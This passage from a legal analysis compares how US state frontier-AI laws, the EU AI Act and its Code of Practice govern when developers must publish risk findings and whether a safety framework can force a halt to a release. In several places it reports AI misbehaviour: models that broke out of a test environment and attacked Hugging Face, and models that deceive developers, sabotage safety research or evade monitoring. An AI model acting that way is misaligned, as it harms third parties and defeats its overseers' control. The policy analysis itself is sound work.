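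Section 10(c) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same words. The act also requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make reports easier to compare but does not affect timing.

The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028, but the section on transparency reports has no later date, so on a plain reading developers owe those reports from 2027. In that first year, a large developer must summarize the assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois doesn't yet require it to have one. A company could argue that it had nothing to summarize. That argument would be weak for a company that already follows a framework in California, because the Illinois definition covers documented protocols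 for managing catastrophic risk, whether or not the company wrote them for Illinois, and because California requires the same summaries.

From 2028, auditors will check compliance with the whole of section 10 each year, and the developer must give them access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it published. They could probably find out when the tests ended and when managers approved the release. But the reporting deadline doesn't require either to come first, so auditors could report the order as a breach only if the developer's own framework specified one.

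Several summaries of these laws leave out "or concurrently with". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois report to clients as required "before deploying" a model, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* does the same. The California floor analysis makes this mistake about SB 53, so the official description given to senators was stricter than the bill's text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) correctly gives the New York rule as "before or at the time of deploying", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* states the Illinois rule correctly.

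The error matters less than it seems, because even if the statutes said only "before", with no minimum interval, a developer could comply by publishing its report an hour before launch. The public would have hardly more time than under "concurrently", and managers could still have made the release decision weeks earlier.

New York and Illinois set one strict condition that developers must meet before release, and even before development. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the administrative costs. The penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day. The statement covers the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not risk findings.

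### Whether earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter

The available evidence mostly suggests that SB 53 never had a requirement to publish before release that lobbying could have weakened. In the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version, which still called the framework a "safety and security protocol", the report is due "before or at the time of" making a model available. An analysis of a later version uses the same phrase.

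MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says that a draft would have required reports "before deploying" a model. This is the best evidence that the draft was stricter than the final text, but the phrase is more likely a loose paraphrase, since many people shortened the final text in the same way.

The bill also seems to have once had a provision on justifying safety decisions, which legislators may have removed or reduced to part of the general summaries. In its letter, the Secure AI Project cites a recommendation for transparency about how developers justify these decisions as the basis for paragraph (c)(3) of the same section. In the enacted law, paragraph (c)(3) instead lets a developer publish its report as part of a larger document. A duty to justify the decision in writing would have been closer to NEPA than anything in the final timing rule.

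SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had the more demanding timetable. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, when they had not yet spent most of the money.

### Internal use

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy, or combine with other software. The developer's own staff are not a third party, so it can use a model internally for any length of time without publishing a transparency report.

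The definition also excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. This is sensible, because otherwise a company would have to publish its risk findings before outside evaluators could help produce them. But it is unclear whether the exclusion applies when a company gives an unreleased model to a few dozen customers and asks for their comments. The company has deployed the model if the customers are mainly using it in their business, but if they are mainly evaluating it, the company doesn't have to publish the report yet. New York has the same definition, while Illinois adds "researching" to the excluded purposes, which makes the exception slightly wider.

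Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries go through a separate, confidential channel. The word "any" suggests that the developer must summarize whatever assessments it makes but need not make a new one each quarter, although its framework must describe how it assesses these risks.

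The bill originally required public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written the day before the Assembly vote, lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents, one of which replaced that disclosure with confidential summaries. The Office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Act instructs the Office to review reports of safety incidents but does not instruct it to review the internal-use summaries.

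New York and Illinois have similar arrangements, but New York's regulator must agree to any schedule other than every three months and may pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's Act expressly allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Illinois's sharing provision mentions only incident reports. These omissions could matter if a summary contained a finding that a federal security agency ought to see quickly.

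Suppose a company's staff begin using a powerful new model in February and plan to release it in July. In March, someone steals the weights. The next quarterly summary might not reach California officials until April, and it would cover the company's risk assessments, which may not mention the theft. The transparency report is due in July, when a criminal could already have been using the model for four months.

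Incident reporting fills only part of this gap. California requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. But theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Assembly committee also lists this narrowing among the concessions to opponents. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The report goes to officials in confidence, and the state's annual account of incidents contains only anonymized and aggregated information.

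The transparency report is poorly suited to addressing harm that begins inside the company, because its deadline depends on a release that may come months later or never.

### A draft, a comment period or a waiting time

Under NEPA, the public could read and comment on draft findings about the Utah railway more than a year before the Board approved the line. None of the three state laws requires developers to publish a draft of the transparency report, take public comments or wait between publishing the report and releasing the model.

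A draft report published well before launch would force the developer to have findings by then, and outside experts could point out a missing test while there was still time to run it. But the draft would also reveal an unreleased product to competitors, and possibly a dangerous ability before the safeguards were ready. The state laws already permit redactions for trade secrets and public safety, so the same rules could apply to a draft, though heavy redaction would leave the experts with little to check.

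Comments have more effect if the company must answer them. Otherwise, it could collect objections and ignore them. If it had to reply to the serious ones, its managers would have to write down their reasons for going ahead, and might discover that those reasons were poor. The law would also have to require more than summaries, since it is hard to criticize a test from a one-paragraph description of its result.

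A waiting period would be the simplest to enforce. If the law required 30 days between publication and release, the developer in the table that fixed its date early could not launch as planned, because its tests ended only three days before that date. Customers, journalists and state officials would have a month to read the findings before release. Managers could still approve the release before the tests ended and then wait 30 days, so the rule wouldn't ensure that the findings came before the decision, but it would make the decision easier to reverse. It would also delay "substantially modified" versions, including some that improve safety, so it would need an exception for urgent fixes. It wouldn't affect internal use unless the legislature also required a waiting period there.

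A much less burdensome change would be to require two more dates in the transparency report, the day the last risk test ended and the day managers approved the release. This would not delay any release and would reveal very little about the product, but it would show which developers had decided before they knew the results.

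## Whether a developer's own safety framework can oblige it to halt

SB 53's frontier AI framework is a better argument that the law can change release decisions than a reporting deadline, which doesn't stop managers from approving a release before they have the test results. Section 22757.12(a), in AGORA's copy of the Act, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty.

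Together, these provisions let a developer make its own commitments legally binding. Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We will not release a model that can seriously help someone build a biological weapon until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its filters." The company finds that its new model can give this help, and the outside testers haven't finished. Releasing the model anyway would break California law, so the company must halt the release. A similar sentence about internal use would bind the company months before any transparency report was due.

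NEPA has no similar requirement. After *Robertson*, the Forest Service could list ways to protect wildlife and then carry out none of them. A closer parallel is the rule that federal agencies must obey their own regulations, which the Supreme Court applied in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). The US Attorney General's regulations left certain deportation appeals to the judgment of a board, and the Court held that he could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations stood. But a developer can rewrite its framework without asking anyone, whereas an agency usually must give public notice and take comments before changing a binding regulation.

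### What the framework has to contain

The Act lists ten topics for the framework, and the developer has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The topics include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, outside assessment, and the security of unreleased model weights. None of them sets a level of risk at which the developer must stop. The legislature let the developer choose the thresholds and decide what happens when a model reaches them.

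An analysis for the California State Assembly says developers must explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" supports the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that a company could admit to doing almost nothing. The enacted text is slightly stricter because it requires a framework to consist of documented protocols. A page saying the company has none probably wouldn't qualify, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document.

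A much more plausible framework would have several tests, a safety committee, and a final clause under which the chief executive weighs the committee's advice and decides. This seems to cover everything the Act requires on the release decision. The company would comply by running the tests and convening the committee, and could then release the model whatever the committee advised. NEPA sets up almost exactly the same arrangement, except that here the company also chooses what to study.

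California could still ask for more detailed frameworks. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues includes the level of detail among the choices the state faces as it implements the Act. But the Act does not expressly authorize any office to write rules on what a framework must contain, so the state would have to seek more detail through guidance or through the Attorney General's view of what counts as a compliant document.

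### Changing the rule before the release

A developer can drop a strict rule from its framework and then has 30 days to publish the change and a justification. The Act doesn't restrict the reasons it may give, so it could apparently cite a competitor's earlier release of a similar model.

The Act also doesn't specify when a change to a framework takes effect. On the reading most favorable to developers, it takes effect immediately, so a company's website could still show a promise for weeks after it stopped being binding.

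There are two reasonable objections to this reading. First, the Act requires the company to comply with the same framework it publishes, which suggests that the public version is binding, and courts must construe the Act liberally to serve its purposes. Second, leaving the old promise online might break the rule against materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework. A cautious legal department would therefore publish the change before the release. The company would get some bad press and have to write a paragraph of justification, but it wouldn't have to wait any minimum time.

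The public justification could still matter in some cases. If a company weakens its rule on biological weapons the day before a launch, outsiders may infer what its tests found, or at least have good reason to ask. Employees who know the test results may object, and those responsible for managing critical safety risks have legal protection if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, though directors may not see a report until after the launch.

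The Act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. If a federal agency's contract required a developer to deliver a model without a promised safeguard, California probably couldn't enforce the promise.

### Eleven minutes of revenue

If a company breaks its framework, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

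Anthropic put its revenue in May 2026 at an annual rate of $47 billion. That is about $89,000 a minute, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about 11 minutes of revenue. For a developer just above the Act's $500 million revenue threshold, the same penalty equals about 17 and a half hours of revenue.

Halting a release would usually cost a developer far more than the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, or about $390 million a month. With a one-month delay, the company would lose sales worth about 390 times the $1 million maximum penalty. A manager who considered only these amounts would release the model and pay the penalty.

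The total penalty could be larger if a court found many violations, but the Act doesn't explain how to count them. A release might count as one violation, or as a new violation each day the model is on the market. Even if violations were counted daily, a month of them would cost at most $30 million, less than six hours of Anthropic's revenue. A company that broke its framework and then claimed in its transparency report to have followed it would probably commit two violations.

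New York's RAISE Act lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher figure is about 34 minutes of revenue at the same rate.

SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention stopping a release or withdrawing a model. The state can recover money when a developer breaks a promise in its safety framework, but it would need another law to get a court order making the developer keep that promise.

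### Why a careful lawyer prefers a vague promise

The duty to comply makes a specific promise riskier than a vague one. If a company promises that two outside firms will test every model for 30 days before release, the Attorney General can prove a breach from the dates of testing and release. A promise of "appropriate testing, taking into account the circumstances" is harder to enforce, because the Attorney General has to prove that no reasonable person would have thought the testing appropriate, and the company will have experts who disagree.

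Before January 2026, breaking a detailed safety promise mainly damaged a company's reputation. SB 53 makes such promises enforceable, which gives companies a reason to weaken them. A lawyer reviewing a detailed promise would sensibly suggest vaguer wording, because it protects the company if something goes wrong, even though the company might do exactly the same testing either way.

Developers also have reasons to be specific. A framework has to define thresholds, so it can't be vague about everything. Customers and employees may want definite commitments, and a company that is already strict has less to lose by writing its practice down. But a strict company bears expenses and delays that its rivals avoid, and OpenAI's recent lobbying suggests that this can matter a lot. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports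 that the company, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wanted the law to require monitoring and stronger security during model development. OpenAI said that its own improvements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could create a "moat" around established developers but might also be needed. Both claims are plausible. A statutory minimum would at least stop the developer with the weakest framework from gaining an advantage over the others, and SB 53 currently sets no such minimum for monitoring or testing.

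### What three developers promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the clearest language on halting. It sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Under the rule for Critical models, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*).

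This is a real stopping rule, and it applies before release. But the quoted clause alone requires OpenAI only to specify the standards, so the halt could end once the company had written them. The separate requirement for safeguards during development largely addresses this problem. OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached Critical, and the framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stricter than the competitor's.

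Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a listed level of dangerous capability can go into general release only after a corporate governance body judges its "safety case" adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Attorney General could show a breach if the body never met or if the company launched the model before the body decided. It would be much harder to show a breach if the body met and was too lenient.

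Anthropic used to have the firmest pledge of the three. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version built around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A bad enough finding about its own model is therefore no longer enough to require a pause, which now also depends on how far behind its rivals are.

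SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, and nothing in it prevented the change. The Act probably never covered the old pledge. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. A developer can evidently keep its more ambitious promises in a document other than its legal framework. A broken promise in the voluntary document might still be a misleading statement, but the duty to "comply with" the legal framework wouldn't apply.

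Of these commitments, OpenAI's could do the most to force a halt, because it describes both a capability and the consequence tied to it. It is also the one that outsiders have accused a company of breaking, partly because its terms are specific enough to be violated.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the company's first launch at the High level for cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety document published with the model, describes the classification as a precaution, since OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. It adds that the classification activated "the associated safeguards".

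The dispute is over which safeguards OpenAI's framework required. Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework called for protections against misalignment for models at the High level for cybersecurity. These protections are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

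OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said its framework required the extra protections only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify the meaning. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

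Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't prove that the new one lacked this ability. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model.

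That last argument seems the most important for SB 53. OpenAI settled a doubtful point in its own favor, in a document that accompanied the release. This was harmless if the framework had always meant what OpenAI said it did. But if OpenAI's reading narrowed the duty, it looks a lot like a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Good faith might not be a complete defense. The Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which could cover what OpenAI said about its compliance, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework.

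The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No court has decided whose reading was right. The case would make a good first test of the Act because the basic facts seem fairly simple, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how strictly a court reads a company's own words.

A similar argument followed in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that on a plain reading the models had reached the Critical threshold, which should have triggered the halt. He also said OpenAI might have a defense, because the threshold refers to finding previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this attack were severe enough.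 OpenAI didn't answer the question directly and promised a technical report after its review. It later announced pauses, but in July neither the public nor the state could tell from the framework's text alone whether the company had to stop.

A large developer must now follow the framework it publishes under SB 53. Nolan describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement, but that description fits only OpenAI's choice of what to put in it.

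### Suits under older laws

California's main action against OpenAI so far concerns the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company in September 2026 and sued it on November 16. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks.

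The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The lawsuit concerns how OpenAI developed and tested its models, rather than a decision to release one. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it used strong monitoring and secure test environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta blamed the attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

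These are allegations, and OpenAI objects to how they portray it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The article also reports that Bonta is asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones.

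Those remedies could affect a company's decisions much more than SB 53's fine. Having to give up profits removes the reason for taking the risk, and a court order can stop the conduct. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are only $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one on false advertising, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The courts had counted the misleading communications as separate violations.

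A broken safety promise can therefore cost a company more than the $1 million cap. If the company publishes a precise commitment, breaks it and keeps advertising it, the state has the basis for a much larger claim. That risk strengthens the case that SB 53 can influence a release, since the Act makes companies publish their commitments, but it also gives their lawyers another reason to prefer vague ones.

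Private groups may also be able to sue without the Attorney General. In November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than SB 53's penalty, which only the Attorney General can recover. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and courts have long allowed plaintiffs to use it against violations of other statutes. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use it to enforce a federal law on bank account disclosures, even though Congress had removed their right to sue under that law directly.

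A court might treat a release that broke a developer's framework as an unlawful practice and order the company to withdraw the model until it complied. SB 53 supports this argument because it preserves rights and remedies under existing law. Developers would reply that the legislature deliberately gave enforcement to the Attorney General alone, and that private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property, which could be difficult for a nonprofit worried about a future catastrophe. If the plaintiffs' argument succeeded, a specific promise in a framework could stop a release, but the court would need to act quickly, especially if the developer planned to publish the model's weights.

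### What auditors could add

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 address a problem that larger fines and private lawsuits cannot fix, which is that people outside a company may not know when it has broken its framework. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project had to argue from published documents and benchmark scores. An auditor with the access that Illinois requires could have read the autonomy tests, asked what the Safety Advisory Group concluded and checked whether it reached that conclusion before the release.

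Auditors might also make the frameworks clearer. An auditor can't easily certify that a company used "appropriate" safeguards if nobody has defined the word, and one who expects to defend the certificate later will ask for a definition. Over several years, this could offset some of the legal pressure towards vagueness. Audits could also make the frameworks vaguer, if developers choose auditors who ask few questions. The developer selects and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing, where the arrangement has a mixed record.

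Timing limits what an annual audit can do about any one release. If a company released a model in February and the auditor examined the decision in December, people would already have been using the model for ten months. The prospect of the audit might make managers more careful in February, especially if an earlier one had gone badly. But an audit can't make up for a framework that commits the company to very little.

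California's SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would instead have outsiders help write the standard. In an early 2025 version, the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and each body would have its own plan for judging whether developers had reduced the risks enough. Certification would be voluntary. To encourage it, the bill would let developers use certification as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by a certified model.

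Certification could fix the most basic weakness in SB 53, because a company could no longer comply by writing itself an easy standard. A certifier could also examine a model before release, when a bad result is most useful. But the liability defense for certified developers is a serious drawback. It would weaken the lawsuits that make companies careful, and developers might look for the most lenient certifier. A company with a dangerous model could also release it without a certificate and accept the legal risk. To force a halt, the law would have to make the certificate compulsory, as the water pollution law of 1970 did for nuclear plants.

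## Whether the EU's duty to mitigate can stop a release

Unlike the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the European Union's AI Act requires a developer to reduce the serious risks it finds, whatever it promises in its own framework. This duty is in Article 55, which has applied since August 2, 2025 to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on those models.

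Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*), whether the risks come from developing, releasing or using the model. Finally, they must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

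A California developer that finds a serious risk can publish the finding and release the model anyway, if it has made no commitment about that risk. In Europe, the same conduct would violate the duty to mitigate in Article 55. The closest environmental parallel is CEQA, which a California agency would violate if it ignored a feasible way to reduce a project's harm.

Article 55 is weak because it doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. A developer that halved a very large risk could claim to have mitigated it. The article also doesn't expressly forbid a release. A developer has to look in the Code of Practice for rules that precise.

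### Who follows the Code

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Companies sign mainly because it makes compliance easier to show. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Signatories don't get immunity, since the Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. This wording comes from the unofficial copy that Zacherl (2025), one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting, put online as *Code of Practice*.

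The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The drafters assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

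Before assessing a model, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess risks and what level it will accept. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the official text, requires the company to have approved this framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market (the Act's term for first supplying it in the EU). The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval.

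The company must then complete a full risk assessment, also before placing the model on the market. It starts by identifying the risks. For every model, it must consider four, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each could cause harm.

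Next it analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Some of the tests must be open-ended ones that could reveal unexpected abilities. The estimate can be a probability or just a label such as "moderate".

The company compares the result with its acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must include measurable "tiers", which are levels of danger based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also adds a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and people may find ways around its safeguards.

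The company then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, which the Code calls the risk acceptance determination. Signatories will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must "not make the model available on the market", restrict its availability, or "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

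Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes this measure as a basis for "go/no-go decisions", which seems right. The measure is stricter than NEPA in two ways. A signatory must base its decision to proceed on the finding, so managers who approved a release unconditionally and read the test results later would breach the Code even if the results were good. A signatory that has judged a risk unacceptable also may not proceed.

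The difficulty is that the same company makes the judgment.

### When the Model Report is due

Signatories explain their decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. They must write the report before placing the model on the market and give the AI Office access to it "by the time they place a model on the market", so they can deliver it on launch day. California's transparency report has a similar deadline.

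A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to include the company's reasons for proceeding, so the delay applies mostly to supporting detail, such as test results and descriptions of safeguards. The AI Office could still have no means of checking those reasons for about the first three weeks after a launch.

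The contents are much more useful than California's summaries. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail. It must describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must provide all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Separately, it must record its key risk decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. An official could therefore probably find out whether managers approved the release before the tests ended, which a reader of a California report cannot do.

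Signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information from the summary.

The company doesn't have to wait for a reply. The Code contains no approval step and no minimum period between report and release, so the AI Office may not read the report until millions of people are already using the model. The rule for later changes is similar. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier justification, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before supplying the changed version, but it has five business days after approving the updated report to send it to the AI Office.

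### A model that fails its cyber test

Suppose a signatory's framework defines a cyber tier as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help in at least one attempt out of ten. For a model at that tier, the framework requires a filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests while expert testers try to get around it. The company's new model succeeds in three attempts out of ten, but its filter blocks only 91% of harmful requests in that test.

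Under its own criteria, the company has to judge the cyber risk unacceptable, so it can't release the model in that form. It could postpone the launch, improve the filter and repeat the full assessment, or it could offer the model only to vetted security firms if a new assessment found the risk of that narrower release acceptable. If customers already had the model, the company would have to restrict or withdraw it as necessary. SB 53 would allow a developer that had made no promise about filters to launch on schedule and report the 91% honestly, but the EU's duty to mitigate would not allow this company to do so.

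The Code also covers the company's own use of the model. While engineers repaired the filter, staff could keep using the model for programming only if the company had judged the risk of that use acceptable. The company might easily show that it was, since employees are less likely than strangers to attack a network, but the Hugging Face attack began inside a developer's own tests.

The result in this example depends on the 99% figure, which the company chose. If it had chosen 90%, the same filter would have passed, leaving aside the safety margin. The Code requires criteria to be "appropriate" and calls on the company to justify why they keep risk acceptable, but it sets no figures. The frameworks that companies write for themselves under US law have the same problem.

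Companies appear to have left themselves a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, and several measured their risk against what competitors had released.

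These scores are a little harsh, because they hold a young industry to the standards of much older ones. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies on what they had written down, which may differ from what they do. But a company using a framework with terms that loose would rarely conclude that a risk was unacceptable, so the rule against proceeding would rarely apply.

The Code makes loose terms harder to defend than California law does. Tiers must be measurable, the framework must be "state-of-the-art", and the AI Office can challenge a company whose criteria fall short. If the company in the example lowered its figure to 90% after the failed test, it would have to record how and why in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office. A company must also approve its framework two weeks before placing a model on the market, which might prevent a rewrite just before a launch. The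 text doesn't make clear whether that rule covers revisions or only the original framework.

A developer that hasn't signed has fewer procedural duties but almost the same substantive ones. It doesn't have to define tiers, make a risk acceptance determination or submit a Model Report. Article 55 still requires it to test the model and mitigate the cyber risk, and it has to find another way to show that it complied. If it launched with only the 91% filter, it would have a hard time arguing that it had mitigated the risk. It might argue instead that monitoring accounts and banning attackers was enough. The Commission couldn't hold the developer to a promise to stop, so it would have to prove that the mitigation was inadequate. The developer would have had no official standard to measure itself against before the launch.

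### The Commission's powers

Article 55 applied for a year before the Commission could punish a breach. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and its AI Office exercises them. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have a longer transition period.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information from a developer |
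| 92 | Evaluate a model itself, if the information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance, mitigation, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes information requests as a preliminary step. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model, then require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Article 93 calls these corrections and restrictions requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one. It can also fine a company for ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation.

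These fines are much larger than California's. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue, whereas SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the EU fine would equal fewer than 11 days of current revenue, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. A manager might still accept the fine in exchange for a successful launch. Withdrawing from the EU market would be harder to accept, since the company would lose the European revenue it took the risk to earn. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam similarly thought an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine, and he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

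People outside the Commission have limited ways to start this process. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on another developer's model can file a complaint about that developer. The AI Office's general complaints tool, which is open to everyone, excludes the duties in Article 55. A citizens' group that objected to a release would therefore have to persuade the AI Office to act, whereas opponents of a railway could take the agency to court under NEPA.

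The AI Office also needs people to read the reports. In July 2025 the chairs who had led the drafting of the safety chapter supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They wrote that urgent deadlines left nobody in the unit free to track where the technology was going.

### Whether any of this applies before release

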